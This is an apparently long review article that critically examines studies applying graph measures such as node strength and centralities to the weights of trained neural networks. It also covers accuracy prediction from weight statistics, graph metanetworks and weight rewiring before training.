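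A consistent way to include the bias is to add a vertex whose activation is always 1 and connect it to each neuron by an edge whose weight is that neuron's bias. A neuron's in-strength then includes its bias once and equals its pre-activation when all its inputs are 1.

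## What patterns have the measures shown in trained networks?

Emanuele La Malfa, Gabriele La Malfa, Giuseppe Nicosia, Vito Latora and a co-author published three early studies between 2021 and 2024 that applied these measures to populations of trained image classifiers, which were small even for their time. They found that node strengths spread out during training, which other teams have also seen. They also reported that the measures distinguish networks by accuracy, task, depth, activation function and architecture, but the evidence for this is weaker because the networks in each comparison usually differed in more than one way.

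### Strength and accuracy on handwritten digits

*Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021) trained hundreds to thousands of networks on MNIST. Some had four dense layers, and others had two convolutional layers followed by two dense ones. All used ReLUs and had on the order of 10,000 or 100,000 parameters. Their starting weights came from normal or uniform distributions at two scales, 0.05 and 0.5. The researchers sorted the trained networks by test accuracy into ten bins, each 0.1 wide and holding at least 50 networks. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.1.

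The distributions of single weights looked much the same in every accuracy bin. As accuracy rose, they became slightly flatter and had heavier tails, meaning more weights far from the average, but the average stayed the same. In convolutional networks, the bins were even harder to tell apart.

Node strength changed more. It clustered around zero early in training and spread out as accuracy rose. In accurate dense networks that started at the 0.05 scale, most neurons had clearly positive or negative strength, and the distributions in the second and third layers had two peaks. The convolutional layers of accurate networks developed long tails of high positive strength. Layer fluctuation also varied more among accurate networks.

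Dense networks that started at the 0.5 scale did not follow the pattern. The most accurate of these networks had a limited spread in all three measures.

Testolin and colleagues had seen a similar change in their deep belief network. Its strengths were normally distributed before learning. Afterwards most were negative, but the distributions in some layers had long positive tails reaching 30 or 40. So more than one team has found this spreading, and in more than one type of network.

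The 2021 study concludes that the measures separate accurate from inaccurate networks. It bases this on overlaid distribution curves and the skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of each distribution. Curves can look clearly different but overlap too much to classify a single network. If a measure is normally distributed in two equally large groups whose averages are one standard deviation apart, the best cutoff misclassifies 31% of networks. The researchers did not train a classifier, so they reported no error rate.

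### How strengths can spread while weights barely change

A small coordinated change in the weights is enough to produce this contrast. Suppose that training adds the same small amount to all $K$ incoming weights of a neuron, and that this amount differs from neuron to neuron with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If the starting weights are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after training

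$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s_{\mathrm{in}}) = K\sigma^2 + K^2\tau^2.$$

The random starting weights largely cancel in a neuron's sum, so their contribution grows only with $K$. The shifts within a neuron all have the same sign, so their contribution grows with $K^2$. The table shows the effect of shifts with $\tau = 0.005$ in a layer with 784 inputs.

| Standard deviation | Start at 0.05 | Start at 0.5 |
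|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | 0.0500 | 0.5000 |
| Weights after training | 0.0502 | 0.5000 |
| In-strengths before training | 1.40 | 14.00 |
| In-strengths after training | 4.16 | 14.54 |

At the smaller scale, the in-strengths become three times as spread out while the histogram of weights hardly changes. At the larger scale, the same shifts increase the spread of the in-strengths by only 4%. This may be why the pattern did not hold in the networks that started at 0.5. It would explain why their strengths did not spread out, but if the spread shrank, something else must have caused that.

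Gradient descent tends to produce such coordinated shifts. For a single training example, it changes the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $k$ by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = -\eta\, g_k\, a_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with neuron $k$'s pre-activation. If none of the activations $a_i$ is negative, all the changes at neuron $k$ have the same sign or are zero, a well-known effect that a lecture on training deep networks at Hacettepe University also covers. The 2021 study scaled its inputs to between 0 and 1 and used ReLUs, so this condition held throughout the network. Different examples push a neuron in different directions, and the pushes partly cancel, but each one moves the neuron's in-strength as a whole. The spread of strengths may therefore be partly a side effect of non-negative inputs. Repeating the experiment with pixel values centred on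 zero would test this for the first layer.

Individual weights can stay close to their starting values even in long training. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, trained networks with two hidden layers on three image datasets, typically for 1,000 passes through the data. In one experiment, they set some starting weights to zero so that the rest formed the letter "a" in the weight matrix. With 512 neurons in each hidden layer, the letter was still visible after training. Weights that started large tended to keep their sign and grow, which would give the weight distribution heavier tails.

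### Accuracy, training time and width

The accuracy bins also differ in how long their networks were trained, so the observed differences between bins could reflect accuracy, the number of training steps or both. Almost any network trained to the end on MNIST scores above 0.9, so the researchers filled the lower bins partly by stopping training early. Networks in the lowest bin are therefore close to untrained, while those in the highest bin have taken many more steps. The researchers acknowledged that it was very hard to find networks whose accuracy naturally levels off at different values, and they left this out of the study.

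Training some networks for the full time on images with shuffled labels could separate the effects of training from those of learning to read digits. Their weights would change over many steps, but their accuracy on test images would stay near 0.1. If their strengths also spread out, the pattern would be a sign of training rather than of learning to read digits.

In *On Learnable Parameters of Optimal and Suboptimal Deep Learning Models*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained dense and convolutional networks for 20 passes through the data, without early stopping. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and sorted the networks into groups of low, middle and high accuracy. Accurate networks were alike, with a small standard deviation of weights and a sharp peak near zero, while inaccurate networks had flatter distributions and differed more from each other. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics*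 reports the opposite for single weights, with slightly flatter distributions in accurate networks.

Width may explain much of the 2024 result. Zheng and colleagues varied the hidden layers of their dense networks from 5 to 200 neurons on MNIST, and up to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A matrix between two layers of 5 neurons has 25 weights, and one between two layers of 200 has 40,000. If both sets of weights came from the same normal distribution, chance alone would make the measured standard deviation vary by about 14% between small networks and by about 0.4% between large ones. Large networks would therefore look more alike than small ones even without training. Jesus and colleagues also found that each weight had to move less in a wide network than in a narrow one to reach the same loss.

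Width affects Zheng and colleagues' finding on node strength even more directly. They defined strength as the sum of a neuron's absolute incoming weights and found that it tended to be higher in accurate dense and convolutional networks. A neuron in the second hidden layer sums 200 weights in the widest MNIST networks and only 5 in the narrowest, so its strength would be 40 times as high in the widest if the weights were the same size. In the vision transformers, whose width stayed fixed at 784, accurate models had lower strengths. This is consistent with width explaining the higher strengths in the other networks, but it is weak evidence because there were only 30 runs per dataset.

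### Spikes in convolutional layers

The 2021 study also followed a single network, with four convolutional and two dense layers, as it trained to an accuracy of about 0.7 on CIFAR-10. As accuracy rose, node strengths in the convolutional layers fell and their distribution developed many narrow spikes, while the distributions in the dense layers stayed smooth. Layer fluctuation grew in every layer except the fifth. Following one network removes differences between networks, but the effects of accuracy and training time cannot be separated, because each more accurate snapshot is also a later one.

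The researchers took the spikes as a hint that certain pixels strongly activate a few parts of the network. In their 2024 study, La Malfa and colleagues found similar spikes in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and suggested that the spikes might represent the number of edges in a digit.

There is a simpler explanation. All outputs of one kernel have the same in-strength, so a 3 by 3 kernel on a 28 by 28 image adds 676 identical values to the distribution. A layer with a few kernels must therefore have a few spikes, even without training. Early in training from small weights, the strengths lie close together, and a smoothed curve merges the spikes into one hump. The spikes become visible as the strengths spread out. The number of spikes would then reflect the number of kernels, which is easy to check.

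### Comparisons between tasks

The 2022 and 2024 studies examined differences other than accuracy, using 30 networks for each setting. For the 2022 study, La Malfa and colleagues trained dense classifiers and autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, usually after passing it through a narrow middle layer.

In the seven-layer classifiers, in-strength had a bell-shaped distribution for both tasks, but a much wider one for CIFAR-10. La Malfa and colleagues linked this to the size of the networks. Input size has such an effect even before training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image of 784, so with starting weights drawn from the same distribution, in-strengths in the first hidden layer would be about twice as spread out for CIFAR-10.

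But the starting weights were not the same, and the two papers contradict each other about them. The 2022 paper gives an initial variance of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The 2024 paper by La Malfa and colleagues gives 0.05 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and justifies the higher value by saying that it can help a network escape poor solutions on harder datasets. The choice determines which task has the wider distribution in the first hidden layer of an untrained network:

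| Initial variances | Standard deviation of in-strength, MNIST | Standard deviation of in-strength, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2022 paper | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| As in the 2024 paper | 6.3 | 39.2 |

If the 2022 experiments used the values in the second row, the distribution for CIFAR-10 was already wider before training. If the printed values are right, training reversed the order. Measuring the same 30 networks before training would show which explanation is correct.

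Some of the other differences between tasks come from the images alone. Activations in the input layer are the pixel values, so they were near 0 and 1 in the MNIST networks, where most pixels are black or white, and more varied in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the images are in colour.

### Bottlenecks and network size

In several of the CIFAR-10 networks, in-strength had a much narrower range in one late layer than in the layers around it. La Malfa and colleagues called this a bottleneck and suggested that it might keep the network from performing well. To test whether the measures vary with performance, they compared dense networks of three sizes, each with seven layers and sigmoid activations.

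| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 28,000 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 450,000 | 0.49 |
| Big | 7 million | 0.54 |

All three networks had the bottleneck in layer 6, so it cannot explain why one was more accurate than another. The other measures also showed the same pattern in all three. Pre-activations had bell-shaped distributions in every layer but the last, and most activations were near 0, with a minority near 1. According to the paper's abstract, the measures distinguish low-performing from high-performing networks, but the networks were mostly similar in this comparison. Any differences could be due to size, since networks with more parameters were also more accurate.

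As the previous section explained, layer widths alone can cause such a narrowing. The paper's table of architectures doesn't list widths, but its parameter counts limit them. Each neuron in the first hidden layer needs 3,072 weights and a bias to take a full CIFAR-10 image as input, so the small network can have at most nine such neurons. It therefore has a severe bottleneck by design, whatever its strengths are. Dividing each in-strength by $\sigma\sqrt{K}$ would remove the effect of width and show whether a bottleneck remains.

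### Activation functions, depth and architecture

Changing the activation function had little effect on node strength in MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, strengths had a bell-shaped distribution around zero in linear networks, tended towards negative values in ReLU networks and had the widest range in sigmoid networks. The neurons' activations distinguished the three types better than any other measure, but this is little evidence about learning. Each activation function has its own range of outputs, so a histogram of the outputs reveals which function a network uses even if the network is untrained.

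In 2022, La Malfa and colleagues reported that the layers of a shallow network have counterparts in a deeper one, matching the three layers of shallow MNIST classifiers to the first, second and last layers of seven-layer ones. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues matched the second and third layers of shallow CIFAR-10 classifiers to the fourth and seventh layers of deep ones, and proposed that deep networks use the same "building blocks" as shallow ones. These matches are based on how similar the curves look. With seven layers to choose from and no matching rule fixed in advance, some layer is likely to look similar by chance. For autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, the 2022 study found that shallow and deep networks were still similar, though less so, whereas the 2024 study found that they diverged.

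The 2024 study added convolutional and recurrent networks. The ranges below cover all the depths and activation functions in each pool.

| Architecture | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.90–0.95 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Convolutional | 0.89–0.96 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Recurrent | 0.84–0.89 | 0.43–0.45 |

On MNIST, dense, recurrent and autoencoder networks had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights, while convolutional networks had more negative ones. Only recurrent networks had many activations between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of near 0 or 1. These patterns come from small pools of networks, and on CIFAR-10 the differences between architectures may also reflect how well the networks performed.

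The distinctive patterns in autoencoders need particular caution because they may come from networks that had barely learned their task. The autoencoders' mean squared error on MNIST was 0.058 to 0.067. If this is an average over pixels scaled from 0 to 1, always outputting the average MNIST image would give an error of about 0.067, so the autoencoders had learned little more than that. On CIFAR-10 their error was 0.83 to 0.93, while the average image would give an error of about 1 if pixels were scaled to a variance of 1.

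In the one comparison in the 2024 study that included untrained networks, La Malfa and colleagues mapped which parts of an image produced the highest pre-activations in recurrent networks. Trained networks responded most to one region in the central part of the image, and untrained networks had no such region. In the version published in August 2024, they compared these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that traces a network's answer back to individual pixels. That method usually highlighted the digit itself, while their measure highlighted the upper part of the image. They left this disagreement to future work. The pre-activation maps are evidence about how networks respond to data, not about node strength.

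### Node strength and a neuron's response

The most informative result is that node strength showed little or no correlation with what a neuron does when the network runs, at least in the networks tested. In 2022, La Malfa and colleagues plotted node strength against pre-activation for sigmoid networks and found little or no correlation. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues repeated the comparison for dense networks and autoencoders with three and seven layers and reported that node strength correlated with neither pre-activation nor activation. They concluded that researchers need measures that take the data into account.

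The result also undermines the 2021 study's idea, which both papers adopt, that high node strength indicates a strong signal and that nodes with low strength are candidates for pruning.

An untrained network would usually show a correlation. Take a layer with independent random weights of mean zero and no biases, and feed it one input with activations $a_1, \ldots, a_K$. Across the neurons of the layer, the correlation between in-strength and pre-activation is then

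$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sqrt{K \sum_i a_i^2}},$$

which is the average activation divided by the root mean square activation. For a typical MNIST image, with an average brightness of 0.13 and a root mean square of 0.33, the correlation is about 0.39. If half of the incoming activations are 0 and half are 1, as in a sigmoid layer pushed to its extremes, it is 0.71. If all are close to 0.5, it is nearly 1. The missing correlation in trained networks is thus a departure from chance, and it would mean that training had largely removed a relation that existed at the start.

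However, the printed formula for node strength counts biases repeatedly, which may also explain the result if the software follows it. Suppose 784 inputs all average 0.5, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the biases have a standard deviation of 0.01. The true in-strength then correlates almost perfectly with the average pre-activation, but counting each bias 784 times lowers the correlation to 0.19. An error of this kind could hide a real relation. Recomputing the plots without the biases, and adding untrained networks, would show how much of the result is due to training.

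### Later work with controls

Later researchers have extended this work more than they have repeated it. *Self-similarity Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites it but builds its graphs from the outputs of hidden neurons instead of from the weights, partly because weight graphs vary widely between architectures.

de Jong and colleagues kept the weights and added some of the missing controls. They started from a theory. It predicts that a layer whose neurons are all about equally well connected is unstable under training, so that small random differences grow until some neurons are strongly connected and others weakly. Strongly connected neurons in neighbouring layers should also connect to each other and form a channel through the network. To test this, they trained 500 networks on each of four datasets, including MNIST, and studied a stack of ten hidden layers with 8 to 11 neurons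 each, depending on the dataset.

In trained networks, a neuron's share of its layer's incoming weight correlated with its share of the outgoing weight. The team then deleted all weights smaller than average and counted the neurons in each layer that still had a path to the output. In untrained networks this number stayed constant from layer to layer, but in trained ones it fell, as expected if the strong connections form a channel. Late in training, the channel also tended to alternate between wider and narrower from one layer to the next.

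These results support the finding that neurons become less equal during training, but they do not confirm the two peaks in the 2021 study. Those peaks separated neurons with positive strength from neurons with negative strength. De Jong and colleagues' theory uses absolute weights and instead separates strongly connected neurons from weakly connected ones.

Part of the correlation between incoming and outgoing weight follows from rescaling symmetry, whatever the task. Because rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change the loss, gradient descent in very small steps keeps the quantity

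$$\sum_i w_{ik}^2 + b_k^2 - \sum_j w_{kj}^2$$

constant for each such neuron. If all weights start small, a neuron whose incoming weights grow must have outgoing weights that grow too. De Jong and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, for which the rule does not hold exactly, but it agrees with their view that the structure arises independently of the training data. It also agrees with what happened when they raised the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.03 to 0.6. The correlation weakened and the channel disappeared, much as the pattern in the 2021 study failed at the larger starting scale.

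The team also examined networks that stayed below 20% accuracy after training. These had the same counts of reachable neurons as before training, so training time alone did not create a channel. This comparison does not fully separate learning from movement of the weights, since a network can fail because its weights hardly move. Networks can also fail after their weights move a long way, as the narrowest networks of Jesus and colleagues had the highest losses and ended up furthest from their starting weights. A channel is not necessary for good performance, since some of the team's networks that started with large weights reached high accuracy without one.

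## Can the measures predict how well a network performs?

The early studies compared distributions by eye, which cannot show how reliably a measure tells a good network from a bad one. A stricter test is to predict the accuracy of individual networks from their weights. Scabini and Bruno built a population of networks well suited to this test in *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2021; published in *Physica A* in 2023).

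### Four thousand networks with one architecture

Scabini and Bruno trained 1,000 networks on each of four image datasets. Every network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 100 ReLU neurons, ten outputs and no biases, for a total of 177,800 weights. They trained all networks for a dataset on the same images in the same order for 30 passes, and only the random starting weights differed. This design avoids the differences in training time that undermined the accuracy bins of *Characterizing Learning Dynamics*.

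The table gives the average test accuracy, in percent, of the worst 100 networks, the 100 around the median and the best 100. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and KTH-TIPS contains pictures of surface textures. All images were greyscale. Guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

| Dataset | Worst 100 | Middle 100 | Best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.3 | 81.0 | 93.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | 27.8 | 63.1 | 81.0 |
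| CIFAR-10 | 17.6 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| KTH-TIPS | 11.4 | 14.3 | 19.8 |

Accuracies in the 2021 population had a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points, and networks that differ only in their random start rarely vary this much. Scabini and Bruno wanted a wide range of accuracies, so they drew the starting weights uniformly from −0.9 to 0.9. These weights have a standard deviation of 0.52, about ten times what He initialisation would give the first layer. With pixels between 0 and 1, the output scores for a typical MNIST image would then have a standard deviation of about 90 before training, so the network would start by giving almost all the probability to an arbitrary digit. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Random Initialization Through Neuronal Rewiring*, Scabini, De Baets and Bruno (2022) trained 100 small convolutional networks on MNIST from ordinary starting weights, and the accuracies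 had a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points. The 2021 results are therefore mostly about how well networks recover from a bad start.

### Eight centralities

A centrality measures how important a vertex is in a graph. Scabini and Bruno ignored the direction of the edges and computed eight centralities for each hidden neuron, then averaged each centrality within each hidden layer. The last column of the table shows whether these averages separated the best 100 networks from the worst 100 on Fashion MNIST.

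| Centrality | What it computes for a neuron | Separated best from worst |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Sum of its weights | Yes |
| Average neighbour strength | Average strength of the neurons it connects to, weighted by the edges | No |
| Current-flow closeness | Closeness to other neurons if the edges were electrical resistors | No |
| Second-order centrality | How irregularly a random walk returns to it | Yes |
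| Subgraph centrality | Number of walks that start and end at it, with long walks counting less | Yes |
| Number of cliques | Number of largest possible groups of mutually connected neurons that include it | Yes |
| Bipartite clustering | Overlap between its neighbours and those of neurons two steps away | Yes |
| Harmonic centrality | Sum of 1/distance over all other neurons | No |

The first three measures use all the weights. For the other five, Scabini and Bruno kept only the positive edges, because some of these measures are uninformative for a fully connected graph.

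Leaving out the middle 800 networks makes the separation look better than it is. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy and both are normally distributed. A single cutoff on the measure would misclassify about 2% of networks when separating the top tenth from the bottom tenth, but about 20% when separating the better half from the worse half. Scabini and Bruno did not train a predictor and test it on new networks, so the error rate for their measures is unknown.

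### Why five of the measures agree

Averaging strength over a layer removes the very information that makes strength a graph measure. If a layer has $n$ neurons with $m$ inputs each, the average in-strength is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{ik} = m\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean weight. The average strength of the first hidden layer is therefore 784 times the mean weight of the first weight matrix plus 100 times the mean weight of the second. Shuffling the weights within each matrix would not change it.

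Scabini and Bruno report in a conference poster, *Artificial neural networks and complex networks*, that hidden neurons had negative average in-strength and out-strength in accurate networks and positive averages in inaccurate ones. The shift per weight is tiny, since an average in-strength of −1 in a layer with 784 inputs corresponds to a mean weight of −0.0013.

Random starting weights can produce a shift of this size before training. With the starting weights of the 2021 study, the average in-strength of the first hidden layer would have a standard deviation of about 1.03 across random starts. The averages in the poster's MNIST plot run from about −2 to 1. Some networks may have started with a slightly lower mean weight, which would make their oversized signals smaller and training easier. Correlating final accuracy with the average strength before training would test this.

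Most of the other successful measures also reflect the balance between positive and negative weights:

- The graph has no triangles, because edges run only between adjacent layers. A clique can therefore contain only two neurons, and the number of cliques at a neuron is just its number of positive edges.
- If positive edges fall at random, the clustering between two neurons of a layer is roughly the smaller of their two shares of positive edges. Clustering should then rise with the number of positive edges and level off, as it does in the study's data.
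- Subgraph centrality is $\sum_j u_j(v)^2 e^{\lambda_j}$, where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix and $u_j(v)$ is neuron $v$'s entry in the corresponding eigenvector. With the starting weights, the largest eigenvalue is about 95 and the next is below 20, so a single term dominates. Its factor $e^{\lambda_1}$ is the same for every neuron in a network and grows with the total positive weight.

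The dominance of one term also explains the almost perfect correlation Scabini and Bruno found between the subgraph centralities of the two hidden layers. They dropped second-order centrality and the number of cliques because each had an absolute correlation with strength above 0.8.

### Six types of neuron

Scabini and Bruno then described each neuron by its strength, clustering and subgraph centrality. They sorted the 300,000 hidden neurons for each dataset into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of $k$ group centres. They called the method "Bag-of-Neurons" after bag-of-words, which describes a text by how often each word occurs. The group centres for MNIST, with each measure scaled by its largest value, were as follows.

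| Type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Clustering | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Subgraph centrality | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The centres were similar for all four datasets. Type 3, with slightly negative strength, made up around 30% of the hidden neurons in the best networks. Type 4, with high subgraph centrality, was more common in the worst.

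Scabini and Bruno concluded that six types of neuron emerge regardless of the task. They chose the number six with the elbow method, which picks the point beyond which adding groups improves the fit only slightly. This method can give an answer even when the data form one continuous cloud. Five of the six types look like slices along a single line from negative to positive strength. Type 4 probably marks a kind of network rather than a kind of neuron, since nearly all the variation in $e^{\lambda_1}$ lies between networks. Running the same grouping on the 4,000 networks before training would show whether the types emerge during training.

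### What plain weight statistics can do

Graph measures are worth their extra complexity only if they predict performance better than simpler descriptions of the weights. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, found that simpler descriptions already predict accuracy well. They trained about 120,000 convolutional networks, about 30,000 on each of four datasets, including SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights and biases, but each had its own random combination of training settings, such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights.

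For each of the four layers, Unterthiner and colleagues computed seven statistics separately for the weights and the biases: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. This gives 56 numbers for each network. For each dataset, they trained a predictor made of many decision trees on 15,000 networks and tested it on the rest. The table shows its $R^2$, the share of the variance in test accuracy that the predictions account for.

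| Input to the predictor | Numbers per network | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Sum of absolute values in each layer | 8 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| Statistics of the whole network | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

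An $R^2$ of 0.993 on MNIST corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, and 0.984 on CIFAR-10 to about 1.5 points. The 56 statistics behind these predictions don't depend on which neuron a weight belongs to, and they leave at most 1.6% of the variance unexplained. Node strength or any other graph measure could therefore improve the predictions only slightly on this collection. A collection of networks that all trained successfully, and whose performance is harder to predict, would be a fairer test of whether graph measures help.

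The training settings alone account for more than 90% of the variance in performance. The weight statistics may therefore predict performance partly because they reflect how a network was trained. Many networks in the collection never performed better than chance, and separating these from the rest already explains much of the variance. Scabini and Bruno's networks were all trained with the same settings, so a predictor could not rely on differences in settings there.

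### Prediction without explanation

Another experiment by Unterthiner and colleagues shows that a successful predictor may depend little on what a network computes. They took a predictor trained on all the weights and biases, then shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks. Its predictions changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points, even though the shuffle scrambles every filter and would probably reduce an accurate network to near-chance accuracy. A predictor based on the 56 statistics would give exactly the same prediction before and after the shuffle.

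The predictor works because the distribution of weights correlates with accuracy among ordinarily trained networks. This correlation does not show that the distribution makes the networks accurate. Unlike the distribution, node strengths change when the weights are shuffled, which is a good reason to study them, but a correlation between strength and accuracy across trained networks would not show causation either.

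Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for simple rules behind the predictions and found no clear ones. A nearly linear predictor using the same 56 statistics reached an $R^2$ of only 0.727 on CIFAR-10. The most promising pattern was that the range of the biases in the first and last layers often correlated with accuracy. The biases all started at zero, so their range partly measures how far training moved them.

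### From one family of networks to another

All the $R^2$ values above come from predicting within a family, meaning networks with the same architecture and dataset. Unterthiner and colleagues also tested their predictors on other families. They measured only how well the predictors ranked networks, because accuracies differ too much between datasets for exact predictions. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means the predictor puts 80% of pairs of networks in the right order.

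| Predictor tested on | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| New networks, same dataset and architecture | 0.85–0.93 |
| Same architecture, different dataset | 0.60–0.80 |
| Much larger residual networks on colour CIFAR-10 | 0.28–0.59 |

For fully connected networks, which are closer to those in the graph studies, τ was 0.91 to 0.94 within a family, 0.56 to 0.81 between networks of different widths on the same dataset, and 0.46 to 0.69 between datasets. Some of the signal is therefore common to many networks, but much of it is specific to one family. Research on architectures, which varies which units are connected instead of the weights, has a similar problem. Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues write in *Breaking the Structure of Multilayer Perceptrons with Complex Topologies* that earlier studies relating wiring to performance gave inconsistent results, which makes them hard to apply elsewhere.

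### Networks that take graphs of networks as input

A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. It can learn which features of the graph matter, so researchers don't have to choose a graph measure in advance. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) represents the input network as a "parameter graph" with at most one edge for each parameter. A convolutional layer gets one vertex for each channel and several parallel edges between two channels, one for each position in the kernel. This avoids the thousands of repeated edges in the pixel-by-pixel graph. Biases become edges from an extra vertex, and skip connections become edges of weight 1.

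A graph neural network then processes this graph by message passing. In each round, every vertex adds up messages from its neighbours:

$$h_k \leftarrow \sum_i \phi(h_i, h_k, w_{ik}),$$

where $h_k$ is the current description of neuron $k$ and $\phi$ is a function that the metanetwork learns. (The full version also updates the descriptions of edges and has a further learned step after the sum.) If $\phi$ simply returns the weight $w_{ik}$ and messages travel only forwards, the sum is the neuron's in-strength. Node strength is thus the result of one round with the simplest possible message. Learned messages can keep signs apart, and further rounds can bring in information from neurons several layers away.

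The sum does not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, so a metanetwork should treat the two versions alike. Lim and colleagues proved that their graph metanetworks do so. They also proved that, for fully connected networks, these metanetworks can express Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor, and that the metanetworks can in principle carry out the input network's own computation. A metanetwork that can represent these functions may still learn the same shortcuts as a simpler predictor.

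Kofinas and colleagues developed a similar approach in 2024, and later versions account for rescaling symmetry, which node strength does not. The main obstacle has been network size. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, note that nearly all earlier methods of this kind were limited to networks with tens of thousands of parameters. The exception, from 2025, handled a language model with about 111 million parameters, but it had to sample 5% of the edges and took more than ten seconds per prediction.

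Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduce the computation by merging vertices in stages. Their metanetwork first passes messages between neurons for a few rounds, then combines all neurons of a layer or attention head into one vertex, and later combines layers into blocks, so most of the processing happens on a small graph. The method is the same as Unterthiner and colleagues' if it merges every layer into fixed statistics at the start, and is an ordinary graph metanetwork if it never merges. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their method on image models with up to 86 million parameters, for tasks such as predicting accuracy on new data and detecting backdoors. It matched or beat ordinary graph metanetworks with less computation, and the gains were largest when there were few example networks to learn from.

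Moharil (2026), in *Temporal Geometry of Deep Networks*, returns to node strength. Its metanetwork takes a series of snapshots of a fully connected network during training. It describes each neuron by its layer, type, ordinary strength and absolute strength, and places it in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so tree-like hierarchies fit into it with little distortion. On tasks that included predicting how well CIFAR-10 classifiers do on new images, the method matched or came close to strong existing ones. This shows that strengths are usable inputs, but matching other methods is not evidence that strength or hyperbolic space improves predictions.

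*Network properties determine neural network performance* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also relies on the course of training. Jiang and colleagues derive the network property in the title from a second graph, not from the weight graph. Each vertex of this second graph is a connection in the neural network, and the edges describe how the weights influence each other's changes under gradient descent. The property is a single number, the "neural capacitance", which they use to predict after a short period of training which pretrained model will do best on a new task. This number depends on the training examples because the gradients do.

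### Changing strengths before training

An intervention can show whether node strength affects performance, which prediction alone cannot. To look for a correlation first, Scabini and colleagues gave 100 small convolutional networks ordinary starting weights, measured how much node strength varied within the layers, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the variance of strength before training and the final accuracy was about −0.3, so this variance accounted for about 9% of the differences in accuracy between networks, far less than the clean separation in the 2021 population might suggest.

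They then changed the strengths without changing the values of the weights. For each receiving neuron in a layer in turn, their method reassigns the incoming weights among the sending neurons, so that sending neurons with high totals so far tend to get the lowest weights. Suppose three sending neurons have totals of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, and the next receiving neuron has weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6. Giving −0.6 to the first, 0.2 to the second and 0.5 to the third brings the totals to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. In the original order, they would have been 0.9, 0.1 and −0.9. The actual method includes some randomness, and a second pass does the same for the receiving neurons. Every layer keeps the same set of weights, so the change does not affect Unterthiner and colleagues' statistics.

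The table gives average test accuracies in percent. The networks in the first three rows have the same small convolutional architecture, and the last two are more recent designs for image classification.

| Network and dataset | Runs | Original weights | Rewired weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 100 | 99.01 | 99.10 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 67.59 | 68.03 |
| Small network, Fashion MNIST, orthogonal weights | 100 | 91.06 | 90.98 |
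| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 72.94 | 73.36 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.29 | 92.37 |
| SL-ViT, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.10 | 89.13 |
| ConvMixer, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.69 | 93.77 |

Rewiring helped most early in training. After one pass through CIFAR-10, the small network's training accuracy was 53.3% with rewiring and 50.2% without it. The final gains were under half a percentage point, and with orthogonal starting weights on Fashion MNIST, rewiring reduced accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. For the three networks with only ten runs, the gains could be due to chance. Scabini and colleagues also redrew each layer several times and kept the version with the highest or lowest variance of strength. On CIFAR-10, high variance lowered the small network's accuracy to 66.81%, while low variance gave 67.77%.

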